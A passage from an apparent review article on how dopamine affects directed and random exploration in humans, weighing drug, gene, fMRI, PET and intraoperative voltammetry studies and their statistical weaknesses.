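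| Tile | λ = 1, θ = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, θ = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open tile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next to it | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Far away | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In the first column, the searcher divides clicks between the good tile and its neighbours. In the second column, weaker generalisation alone makes the neighbours less attractive, so the searcher goes back to the good tile. In the third column, a larger bonus makes any new tile look better than the good one.

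The results for patients off medication resembled the third column. These patients had a larger uncertainty bonus than either of the other groups, and they generalised less than controls. Patients on medication fell between the other two groups in generalisation and did not differ significantly from either. Average τ was similar in all three groups, though it varied more among patients off medication. Meder and colleagues concluded that a lack of dopamine increases directed exploration and that L-dopa returns it to the level of controls.

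### What else a large bonus could mean

The bonus in this model is hard to distinguish from a reluctance to click the same tile twice. Every closed tile gets a bonus, but open tiles get none because they have almost no uncertainty left. Unlike the model in the L-dopa experiment, this one has no term for repeating or avoiding earlier choices. Anyone who rarely returns to an open tile, for whatever reason, is therefore likely to have a high estimated θ.

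The pattern of clicks also makes curiosity a doubtful explanation. A searcher drawn to uncertainty should prefer distant tiles, or have no preference if λ is very small. Patients off medication most often clicked a tile next to the last one, and did so more often than the other groups. They may have been moving the mouse as little as possible, or working along the grid without paying much attention to the rewards. Meder and colleagues suggest that future studies record mouse movements and mistaken clicks.

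The model also predicted individual clicks less well in patients off medication, but it may still be right for them, because a person who keeps returning to one tile is easier to predict than one who varies their choices. The model's accuracy score runs from 0 for guessing among 64 tiles to 1 for perfect prediction, and a model that correctly narrowed every choice to 20 equally likely tiles would score only 0.28. In all three groups, the full model outperformed versions that lacked generalisation or the uncertainty bonus, or that used a different rule for random choices. None of these versions included a preference for nearby tiles or a reluctance to repeat choices, so the comparison can't rule those explanations out.

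Random assignment makes the comparison between the two patient groups more trustworthy than the comparison with controls, but each patient was tested only on or only off medication, so differences between the groups could have added to the effect of the drug. Patients off medication had taken their last dose about four hours earlier on average, whereas most studies withhold L-dopa overnight. The improvement on medication was nevertheless much larger than in earlier studies. The task may be unusually sensitive, or part of the difference may be due to chance. Testing the same patients both on and off medication would help to decide between these explanations.

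Meder and colleagues say their results agree with the experiment in which a drug made monkeys choose new pictures more often. But that drug raises dopamine by blocking the dopamine transporter, whereas the patients explored more when they had too little dopamine.

### Two genes

Dopamine signalling differs between people, partly because of their genes. The enzyme COMT breaks down dopamine, mainly in the prefrontal cortex. Its gene has two common versions, Met and Val. Met produces a less active enzyme, so people with at least one copy of Met probably have more prefrontal dopamine than those with two copies of Val. People with two copies of the T version of another gene produce more DARPP-32, a protein that helps neurons in the striatum respond to dopamine.

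Frank, Doll and colleagues (2009), in *Prefrontal and striatal dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in exploration and exploitation*, studied both genes with a task in which people learned when to respond. People with the Met version explored more when they were less certain whether another response time would pay better. Frank and colleagues linked DARPP-32 and a gene for the D2 receptor instead to exploitation, the gradual adjustment of response times towards those that had paid well.

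Unlike that task, the one used in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, 2018) was designed to separate directed from random exploration. The participants were 116 people who had published their own commercial gene test results. They played 30 short games with two slot machines, each labelled safe or risky. A safe machine always paid the same amount and a risky one varied around its average, but the labels did not indicate how much a machine paid on average.

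With one safe and one risky machine, an uncertainty bonus should shift the probit model's choice curve towards the risky machine. With two risky machines, Thompson sampling should flatten the curve.

The risky label shifted choices more in the 89 people with at least one copy of Met than in the 27 without, which agrees with the 2009 finding. People with Met also chose less consistently in general, but their inconsistency did not depend more on total uncertainty than that of people without Met.

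Results for the striatal gene were mixed. People with two T copies had a steeper choice curve when both machines were safe, and the curve flattened more when both were risky. The paper describes this as less random exploration, but it also defines random exploration as the effect of total uncertainty on choice, which was larger in this group. Both descriptions can be true, because a larger weight on V/TU makes choices more consistent at every level of uncertainty, especially when uncertainty is low. People with two T copies also shifted less towards the risky machine in one analysis, but not in another that used the Kalman filter's estimates of uncertainty.

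A shift towards the risky machine could also reflect a taste for gambling. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras point out that someone who learns more from good surprises than from bad ones would overvalue variable payoffs. This would explain their DARPP-32 result only if people with two T copies learned less from gains, which appears to be the opposite of what Frank and colleagues found. Comparing early and late choices could help distinguish a taste for gambling from an uncertainty bonus. The standard deviation of a risky machine's estimated average falls from 3.7 after one press to 1.8 after five, so an uncertainty bonus should shrink by about half, while a taste for gambling need not change.

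### Why small gene studies often mislead

Single common gene variants usually have very small effects on behaviour. If the Met version raised the uncertainty bonus by a tenth of a standard deviation, a simple comparison of 27 people with 89 would detect the effect only about 7% of the time. The measured difference would have to be at least 0.43 standard deviations, more than four times the true difference, to reach statistical significance. About one in ten significant results would be in the wrong direction.

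Chance findings are another problem. If one in ten of the gene effects that researchers test is real, studies of this kind would produce about six false positives for every true positive. Discover raised the same worry when the 2009 study appeared. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras also call their sample small by the standards of behavioural genetics.

Their significance tests have more than 34,000 degrees of freedom, roughly one for each choice, even though genes differed only among 116 people. The evidence is weaker than the tests suggest unless the statistical model fully allowed for other differences between individuals.

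Still, the two COMT results are more reassuring together than either is alone, because the second study grouped people the same way as the first and found an effect in the same direction. But two small studies can't establish the effect, especially since we don't know how many failed attempts went unpublished. The parameters may also be unstable. In the tyrosine study, the correlation between people's two sessions was about zero for β and 0.59 for θ. Tyrosine accounts for some of that instability, but a measure that varies so much within a person is poorly suited to studying the effects of a fixed genotype.

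### Blocking dopamine receptors

Amisulpride blocks D2 and the related D3 receptors, mostly without affecting other chemical systems. Experiments with it have given four different results, partly because the researchers measured different things.

In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, Magda Dubois and colleagues (2021) gave 60 people either amisulpride, propranolol (which blocks some of noradrenaline's receptors) or a placebo. Participants picked apples from three trees. They had either one pick or six, and having six gave them more reason to learn about the trees. Choosing a tree they already knew to be poor is a sign of exploration that ignores value. Amisulpride did not change how often people did this, but propranolol made them do it less often.

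In *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* (2022), Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues had 69 people harvest trees that yielded fewer apples each time, and counted moving to a new tree as exploration. Amisulpride did not change how often people moved overall, though they moved more in the first half of the task. It made their decisions depend more on the last harvest and the travel time to the next tree. Leaving a tree is weak evidence of curiosity, because a person may leave just because the apples are running out, and what they learn about one tree doesn't help them choose a better one later.

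Lin, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* that people chose the less rewarding of two symbols more often if one had also appeared in trials with punishments. Amisulpride removed this effect at high stakes. The researchers counted any choice of the lower-valued option as exploration, so they could not tell whether these choices reflected directed exploration, random exploration or just caution.

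By contrast, *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism* reports that people with more amisulpride in their blood explored more. But the researchers did not assign those blood levels at random, so another difference between these people could explain the link.

### Direction of effects

The second column shows what each drug, disease or gene probably does to dopamine.

| Study and comparison | Dopamine | Exploration |
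|---|---|---|
| Chakroun and colleagues: L-dopa | Higher, mainly in the striatum | Less directed; random unchanged |
| Chakroun and colleagues: haloperidol | Unclear at this dose | No detectable change |
| Brands and colleagues: tyrosine | Higher | Less random; directed unchanged in the planned model, lower in the later one |
| Meder and colleagues: patients off medication, compared with on | Lower | More directed; random unchanged on average |
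| Frank and colleagues: Met version of COMT | Higher in the prefrontal cortex | More directed |
| Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras: Met version of COMT | Higher in the prefrontal cortex | More directed; choices less consistent overall |
| Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras: two T copies for DARPP-32 | Stronger effect in the striatum | Less directed in one of two analyses; choices more consistent |
| Dubois and colleagues: amisulpride | D2 and D3 receptors blocked | No change in choices that ignore value |
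| Cremer and colleagues: amisulpride | D2 and D3 receptors blocked | More switching early on, no change overall |
| Lin and colleagues: amisulpride | D2 and D3 receptors blocked | Removed the extra exploration linked to past punishment |
| *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism*: amisulpride | D2 and D3 receptors blocked | More at higher blood levels |

The L-dopa results are a problem for the bonus theory, which predicts that more dopamine makes uncertain options more attractive. In both L-dopa studies, more dopamine went with a smaller bonus. The L-dopa results don't support the gain theory either, because it predicts a change in β, which only the tyrosine study found. But people took these drugs before they learned the payoffs, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of dopamine at the moment of choice.

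### Is it the bonus or the reward?

A drug could shrink the estimated bonus without affecting anyone's interest in uncertainty. Suppose that extra dopamine makes expected payoffs count g times as much in a choice, while uncertainty and habit count the same as before. Then

β[gμ + θσ + ρL] = gβ[μ + (θ/g)σ + (ρ/g)L]

A researcher who fits the usual model would find that β had risen and θ and ρ had fallen. If g were 1.25, the estimates for the man on placebo would change from 0.29 to 0.36 for β, from 1.34 to 1.07 for θ and from 4.11 to 3.29 for ρ.

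Brands and colleagues found this pattern with their later model. If that model combines its terms in the same way, a greater weight on payoffs alone could explain all three of tyrosine's effects.

A change in how much payoffs count explains the L-dopa results less well. In healthy men, θ fell without a detectable change in β or ρ. In patients off medication, both θ and τ should have risen if payoffs counted for less, but average τ stayed the same. These two studies are therefore better evidence for a change in the bonus itself, although with groups this small they could easily have missed a modest change in the other parameters.

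Fitting one model to all three data sets would be an easy check. The model would need a term for the longer history of choices, which neither L-dopa study included, and a preference for nearby tiles in the grid task.

### Task, baseline or brain region?

Differences between tasks probably explain much of the disagreement about amisulpride, since leaving an exhausted tree is a different behaviour from avoiding a symbol linked to punishment. Task differences do not easily explain why the monkeys and the patients differed, because in both cases the attractive options were ones they had never tried.

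Alternatively, the effect of dopamine may depend on how much a person already has. Many researchers think that the prefrontal cortex works best at an intermediate level of dopamine, so extra dopamine would help people who have little and impair those who have a lot. *COMT Val158Met Genotype Determines the Direction of Cognitive Effects* supports this idea for working memory. Tolcapone, which blocks the COMT enzyme, improved performance in people with the Val version and worsened it in people with the Met version. It also made the Val group more averse to risk and the Met group less averse.

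In *Dopamine and Risky Decision-Making in Gambling Disorder*, however, the two people whose risk-taking fell most on tolcapone both had two copies of Met, the opposite of the earlier pattern. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about genes from so few people.

So far, people's starting dopamine levels don't explain much about directed exploration. Patients with Parkinson's disease have far less dopamine than healthy young men, yet L-dopa appeared to reduce directed exploration in both. Chakroun and colleagues also found no sign that the drug's effect depended on blink rate or working memory, which are rough, indirect indicators of a person's usual dopamine level. However, their sample of 31 could reveal only a strong relationship.

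The human results fit better if dopamine's effect depends on the brain region. L-dopa, which raises dopamine mostly in the striatum, reduced directed exploration, while the Met version of COMT, which raises it mostly in the prefrontal cortex, was associated with more directed exploration. One of the two DARPP-32 analyses also fits. But the evidence for the prefrontal effect comes entirely from two small gene studies. The monkey results also don't fit, because blocking the dopamine transporter should raise dopamine in the striatum and so reduce directed exploration.

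Tolcapone could provide a direct test, since for a few hours it roughly mimics the lifelong effect of the Met version. Researchers could give the same people tolcapone, L-dopa and a placebo on different days, using a task that separates directed from random exploration. If the region matters, tolcapone should increase the uncertainty bonus and L-dopa should reduce it. If both drugs reduce it, the gene results are probably either false positives or due to a lifelong effect of the gene that a single dose can't reproduce.

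## Brain imaging in people: confidence, prediction error and uncertainty

In drug and gene studies, researchers infer what dopamine does from people's choices. With brain imaging, they can also track brain activity from one decision to the next and check whether it rises and falls with confidence or uncertainty. But the most common imaging method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), does not detect dopamine.

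An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in an area become more active, extra blood flows there over the next few seconds. In the midbrain, dopamine neurons lie among neurons that release other chemicals, and the scan doesn't show which of them caused the change. Blood flow also depends on the signals an area receives, including signals that inhibit its neurons, so a stronger reading doesn't necessarily mean that dopamine neurons fired more. The midbrain is also hard to image because it is small and shifts slightly with every heartbeat.

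### Confidence while waiting for a better offer

Schwartenbeck and colleagues had people play the waiting game from Friston's simulations during fMRI, and used midbrain activity as a "proxy" for dopamine. They scanned 26 people and analysed data from 24. Each game began with an offer of 9 to 15 pence or 29 to 35 pence. Participants could accept it or risk losing it by waiting for an offer of 80 pence, which became less likely as the game went on. Games lasted four or eight trials. Participants played 108 games before the scan, so they had little left to learn during it.

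Nobody can observe precision directly, so the researchers estimated it from each person's choices. For each person they fitted the upper limit on precision (8 in Friston's formula), the expected risk of losing the offer and the sensitivity to money. The fitted model gave a precision estimate for every trial. It explained 81% of the variance in choices overall, but between 14% and 98% for individuals, so the estimates were rough for some people.

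Activity in both the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area rose with precision. Changes in precision, which the theory links to dopamine bursts, had no significant effect after correction for testing the whole brain. The method may have missed an effect, because each trial lasted 3.5 seconds and the slow blood-flow responses to successive trials overlapped.

Precision also correlated with activity in visual, parietal and frontal areas, the striatum and the cerebellum. Active inference predicts such a broad effect because precision influences perception as well as choice, but attention could also explain it. Schwartenbeck and colleagues set precision to zero once a participant had accepted or lost an offer and had nothing left to decide, so any area that is more active during decisions would appear to track precision. The analysis included a separate term for button presses, which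 should have removed some of this difference in activity.

### Precision, value or prediction error?

Precision is hard to separate from value and prediction error in this game. As in Friston's simulations, a high offer raises both precision and expected winnings, which produces a positive prediction error, and losing the low offer lowers both, which produces a negative one.

To check whether expected value could explain their result, Schwartenbeck and colleagues added it and the current offer to the analysis. Precision still predicted activity in the ventral tegmental area, but its effect in the substantia nigra just missed significance. In the model, precision is a nonlinear function of expected value that also includes the entropy of the outcomes. The check therefore doesn't fully rule out expected value, because a midbrain signal that tracked value nonlinearly could look like precision.

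They did not add a prediction error because, they argued, participants already knew the odds and had no values to learn. But TD errors continue after learning is complete. A high offer changes the expected reward, just as the light did for Schultz's trained monkeys. *Distinct temporal difference error signals* reached a similar conclusion from recordings in mice. It found that signs of confidence emerge from TD errors, so observing these signs does not show that dopamine carries a separate confidence signal.

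### Do people choose variety for its own sake?

Active inference also predicts that people value both the utility and the entropy of outcomes. In the waiting game, a model with both terms explained slightly more of the variance in choices than one with utility alone (81% against 78%), and did so for 21 of the 24 participants.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, tested the entropy term more directly. Twenty hungry students made 300 choices between lotteries, each containing one to four equally likely snacks. The researchers used only snacks that the student neither loved nor disliked. On half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utility but different numbers of snacks.

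After allowing for utility and risk, 14 students significantly preferred more entropy, while three significantly avoided it. The full active inference model fitted 15 of the 20 students better than the utility model did. One student accounted for about two thirds of the active inference model's total advantage, although the researchers designed their main comparison to limit the influence of such outliers. When the researchers gave every student the same precision, the utility model had a slightly better total score, partly because another student strongly disliked variety.

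A second experiment with 19 people replaced the snacks with coloured squares that had no monetary or food value. People still tended to pick the option with more colours, so the first result is less likely to have come from errors in measuring how much they liked each snack. But people may have been drawn to the fuller display rather than to the uncertainty. Unequal odds would separate these two explanations. Four snacks with chances of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% fill the screen as much as four equally likely ones, but their entropy is 0.85 bits instead of 2.

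The preference is not evidence of curiosity either, because, as Schwartenbeck and colleagues point out, seeking entropy in this sense does not aim to reduce uncertainty. The result supports the 2014 formula, which rewards a spread of outcomes. The later formula rewards information. There is nothing to learn about the odds of a snack lottery, so this formula predicts no preference for variety unless the modeller treats the winning snack as a hidden state that the draw reveals. Neither experiment measured brain activity, so they provide no evidence on whether dopamine signals precision.

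### Two kinds of uncertainty in the prefrontal cortex

Bayesian reinforcement learning needs estimates of uncertainty even if dopamine does not carry them. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, Momchil Tomov and colleagues scanned 31 people as they chose between safe and risky slot machines. They looked for brain activity that tracked the two kinds of uncertainty in their probit model, relative uncertainty, which guides directed exploration, and total uncertainty, which governs random exploration.

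Relative uncertainty was associated with activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and total uncertainty with activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher and farther back. The relative uncertainty result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole brain. It depends on a location that Tomov and colleagues took from an earlier study by David Badre and colleagues, which is a legitimate way to test a specific prediction. The dorsolateral area responded significantly to total uncertainty and not to relative uncertainty, but the difference between the two responses was not significant.

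Tomov and colleagues also used activity in each area to estimate how uncertain a person was on each trial. If the brain uses these signals, adding the estimates to the probit model should help it predict choices. The table shows the change in a score that penalises extra parameters, where positive numbers mean improvement.

| Estimate added to the model | From the rostrolateral area | From the dorsolateral area |
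|---|---|---|
| Relative uncertainty | +3 | −9 |
| Total uncertainty | −12 | +51 |

Separate signals would produce this pattern, though an improvement of 3 is small. Brain stimulation provides better support for the rostrolateral area's role. Tomov and colleagues cite an experiment in which inhibiting this area reduced directed exploration but not random exploration.

Studies using other methods also link the prefrontal cortex to uncertainty. *Neural and sympathetic activity associated with exploration in decision-making* found that blood flow in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex rose with the entropy of people's choices when rewards were random. *Different types of uncertainty distinguished by monkey prefrontal neurons* found separate groups of cells for uncertainty about the coming feedback and about a change of context.

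Tomov's whole-brain search for total uncertainty identified areas of the cortex and thalamus, not the dopamine midbrain. This fits the idea that the cortex computes uncertainty and dopamine affects how the rest of the brain uses it. Chakroun found that L-dopa weakened uncertainty-related activity in the insula, which hints at such an influence. But fMRI can easily miss a small signal in the midbrain, so Tomov's result does not rule out an uncertainty signal there.

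### Free dopamine receptors and consistent choices

Positron emission tomography (PET) gives more direct evidence about dopamine. Researchers inject a radioactive tracer that binds to dopamine receptors, and the scanner measures where it collects. Dopamine competes with the tracer, so more dopamine leaves fewer receptors free and weakens the signal.

In *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (Adams, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2020), 75 people learned whether to press a button or hold back for each of four pictures. Two pictures offered a chance to win 10 pence, and the other two a chance to avoid losing 10 pence. The correct response brought the better outcome 80% of the time. Twenty-five of the participants also had a usable PET scan, made with a tracer for D2 and D3 receptors.

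People with more free receptors in the limbic striatum, the part most associated with motivation, chose less consistently. In the active inference model, the limit on their precision was lower, and in the reinforcement learning model they made more lapses. If more free receptors indicate lower tonic dopamine, people with more dopamine chose more consistently. The gain theory of Humphries and colleagues and the precision theory both predict this, but Beeler's mice with extra dopamine chose less consistently.

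The details fit the gain theory less well. Lapses are errors that occur at the same rate however large the difference in value, whereas gain should change how strongly value influences choice. The model's measure of that influence, on its own, had no significant relationship with free receptors. But it contributed heavily to a combined measure of consistency from both models, which was strongly related to free receptors.

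The number of free receptors is also an ambiguous measure of dopamine. Someone with 100 receptors, 40 of them occupied, has 60 free, and so does someone with 80 receptors and 20 occupied, even though the first probably has more dopamine. Adams and colleagues suggest scanning people before and after a drug that depletes dopamine, which would help to separate dopamine levels from the total number of receptors. They had only one scan per person, up to 15 days from the behavioural test, so they could not show that anyone's choices became steadier as their dopamine rose.

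The same study compared how well the two theories' models fitted behaviour. Across all 75 people, four reinforcement learning models fitted better than active inference. Among the 26 who performed above chance with every picture by the end, active inference fitted best by a small margin. The active inference model's precision could grow as a person learned, whereas the reinforcement learning models had fixed learning rates and noise. The comparison therefore did not include a Bayesian learner such as Kalman TD, whose learning rate falls with experience.

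### Measuring dopamine during brain surgery

Surgeons treating tremor or Parkinson's disease sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain while the patient is awake. If the patient consents, researchers can briefly place a carbon fibre along the same path and use voltammetry to estimate dopamine levels ten times a second. *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context* explains that a statistical model, trained on laboratory solutions of known composition, converts the electrical current into concentrations. The accuracy of the estimates therefore depends on how well the model works in living tissue.

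Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, recorded dopamine in the caudate, part of the striatum, in three patients with essential tremor. Doctors do not think essential tremor disrupts the dopamine system, so these patients are a better guide to healthy brains than patients with Parkinson's disease. During the recordings, the three patients chose between symbols that could win or lose them a dollar.

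Across all trials, dopamine did not differ significantly between positive and negative TD errors. On trials with possible gains, it was significantly higher within 0.3 seconds of positive errors, but there was no significant difference on trials with possible losses. The researchers then tried a model that learns about rewards and punishments separately. When they sorted the loss trials by that model's errors, dopamine was lower 0.4 to 0.6 seconds after worse-than-expected punishments. The separate model also explained choices better, both in the patients and in 42 healthy adults.

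These are some of the most direct data on human dopamine and learning, but they are fragile. The statistical tests treated 1,164 prediction errors from only three people as independent observations, and several differences barely reached significance. The loss result also depends on the model used to sort the trials.

In an earlier experiment, *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, Kenneth Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine while people made a series of bets on a simulated market. They found that dopamine combined the ordinary prediction error with a signal about missed outcomes. For example, someone who bets 20 of their 100 points before the price rises by 10% gains 2 points but could have gained 10 by betting everything. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* proposes that the signal about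 missed outcomes comes from a partner system suited to predicting unpleasant events.

Social context also seems to affect dopamine levels. The substantia nigra study recorded four patients with Parkinson's disease as they accepted or rejected proposed splits of 20 dollars. *Balancing Risk and Reward* reports that dopamine was higher when patients rejected an unfair offer from a human than when they rejected one from a computer.

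Surgeons can also record the firing of neurons instead of measuring dopamine. *A computational approach to “free will” constrained by the games we play* describes such recordings from the substantia nigra of patients with Parkinson's disease during a gambling game. Sands and colleagues regard these recordings as clear evidence that the firing of probable dopamine neurons follows reward prediction errors.

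### Telling the two accounts apart

The surgical recordings support prediction errors over precision as the explanation of fast dopamine signals in people, at least when gains are at stake. They do not rule out precision, because none of these experiments varied confidence while holding the prediction error constant. Active inference did predict the midbrain result, but reinforcement learning may explain it equally well.

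Imaging also offers some support for a Bayesian refinement of prediction errors. In *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues (2017) combined fMRI with drugs that act on dopamine and found that dopamine affects how the brain scales prediction errors to the variability of rewards. Because the experiment changed dopamine, it links the scanner signal to dopamine more closely than a correlation can. But the study concerns the variability of rewards, not uncertainty about their average.

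A better test would use equal prediction errors that start from different levels of value. Suppose four prizes have utilities of −3, −2, −1.6 and −0.6 in the active inference model, and a person who has learned which prize is coming unexpectedly learns that it will be a better one. Upgrades from −3 to −2 and from −1.6 to −0.6 both raise value by 1, so with no discounting the TD error is the same. With Friston's settings, precision rises from 2 to 2.7 in the first case and from 3.1 to 5 in the second, an increase almost three times as large.

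An fMRI experiment could compare the two upgrades if it left enough time between events for blood flow to settle. An electrode in the striatum would be better, because it could show whether dopamine itself responded more to the second upgrade.
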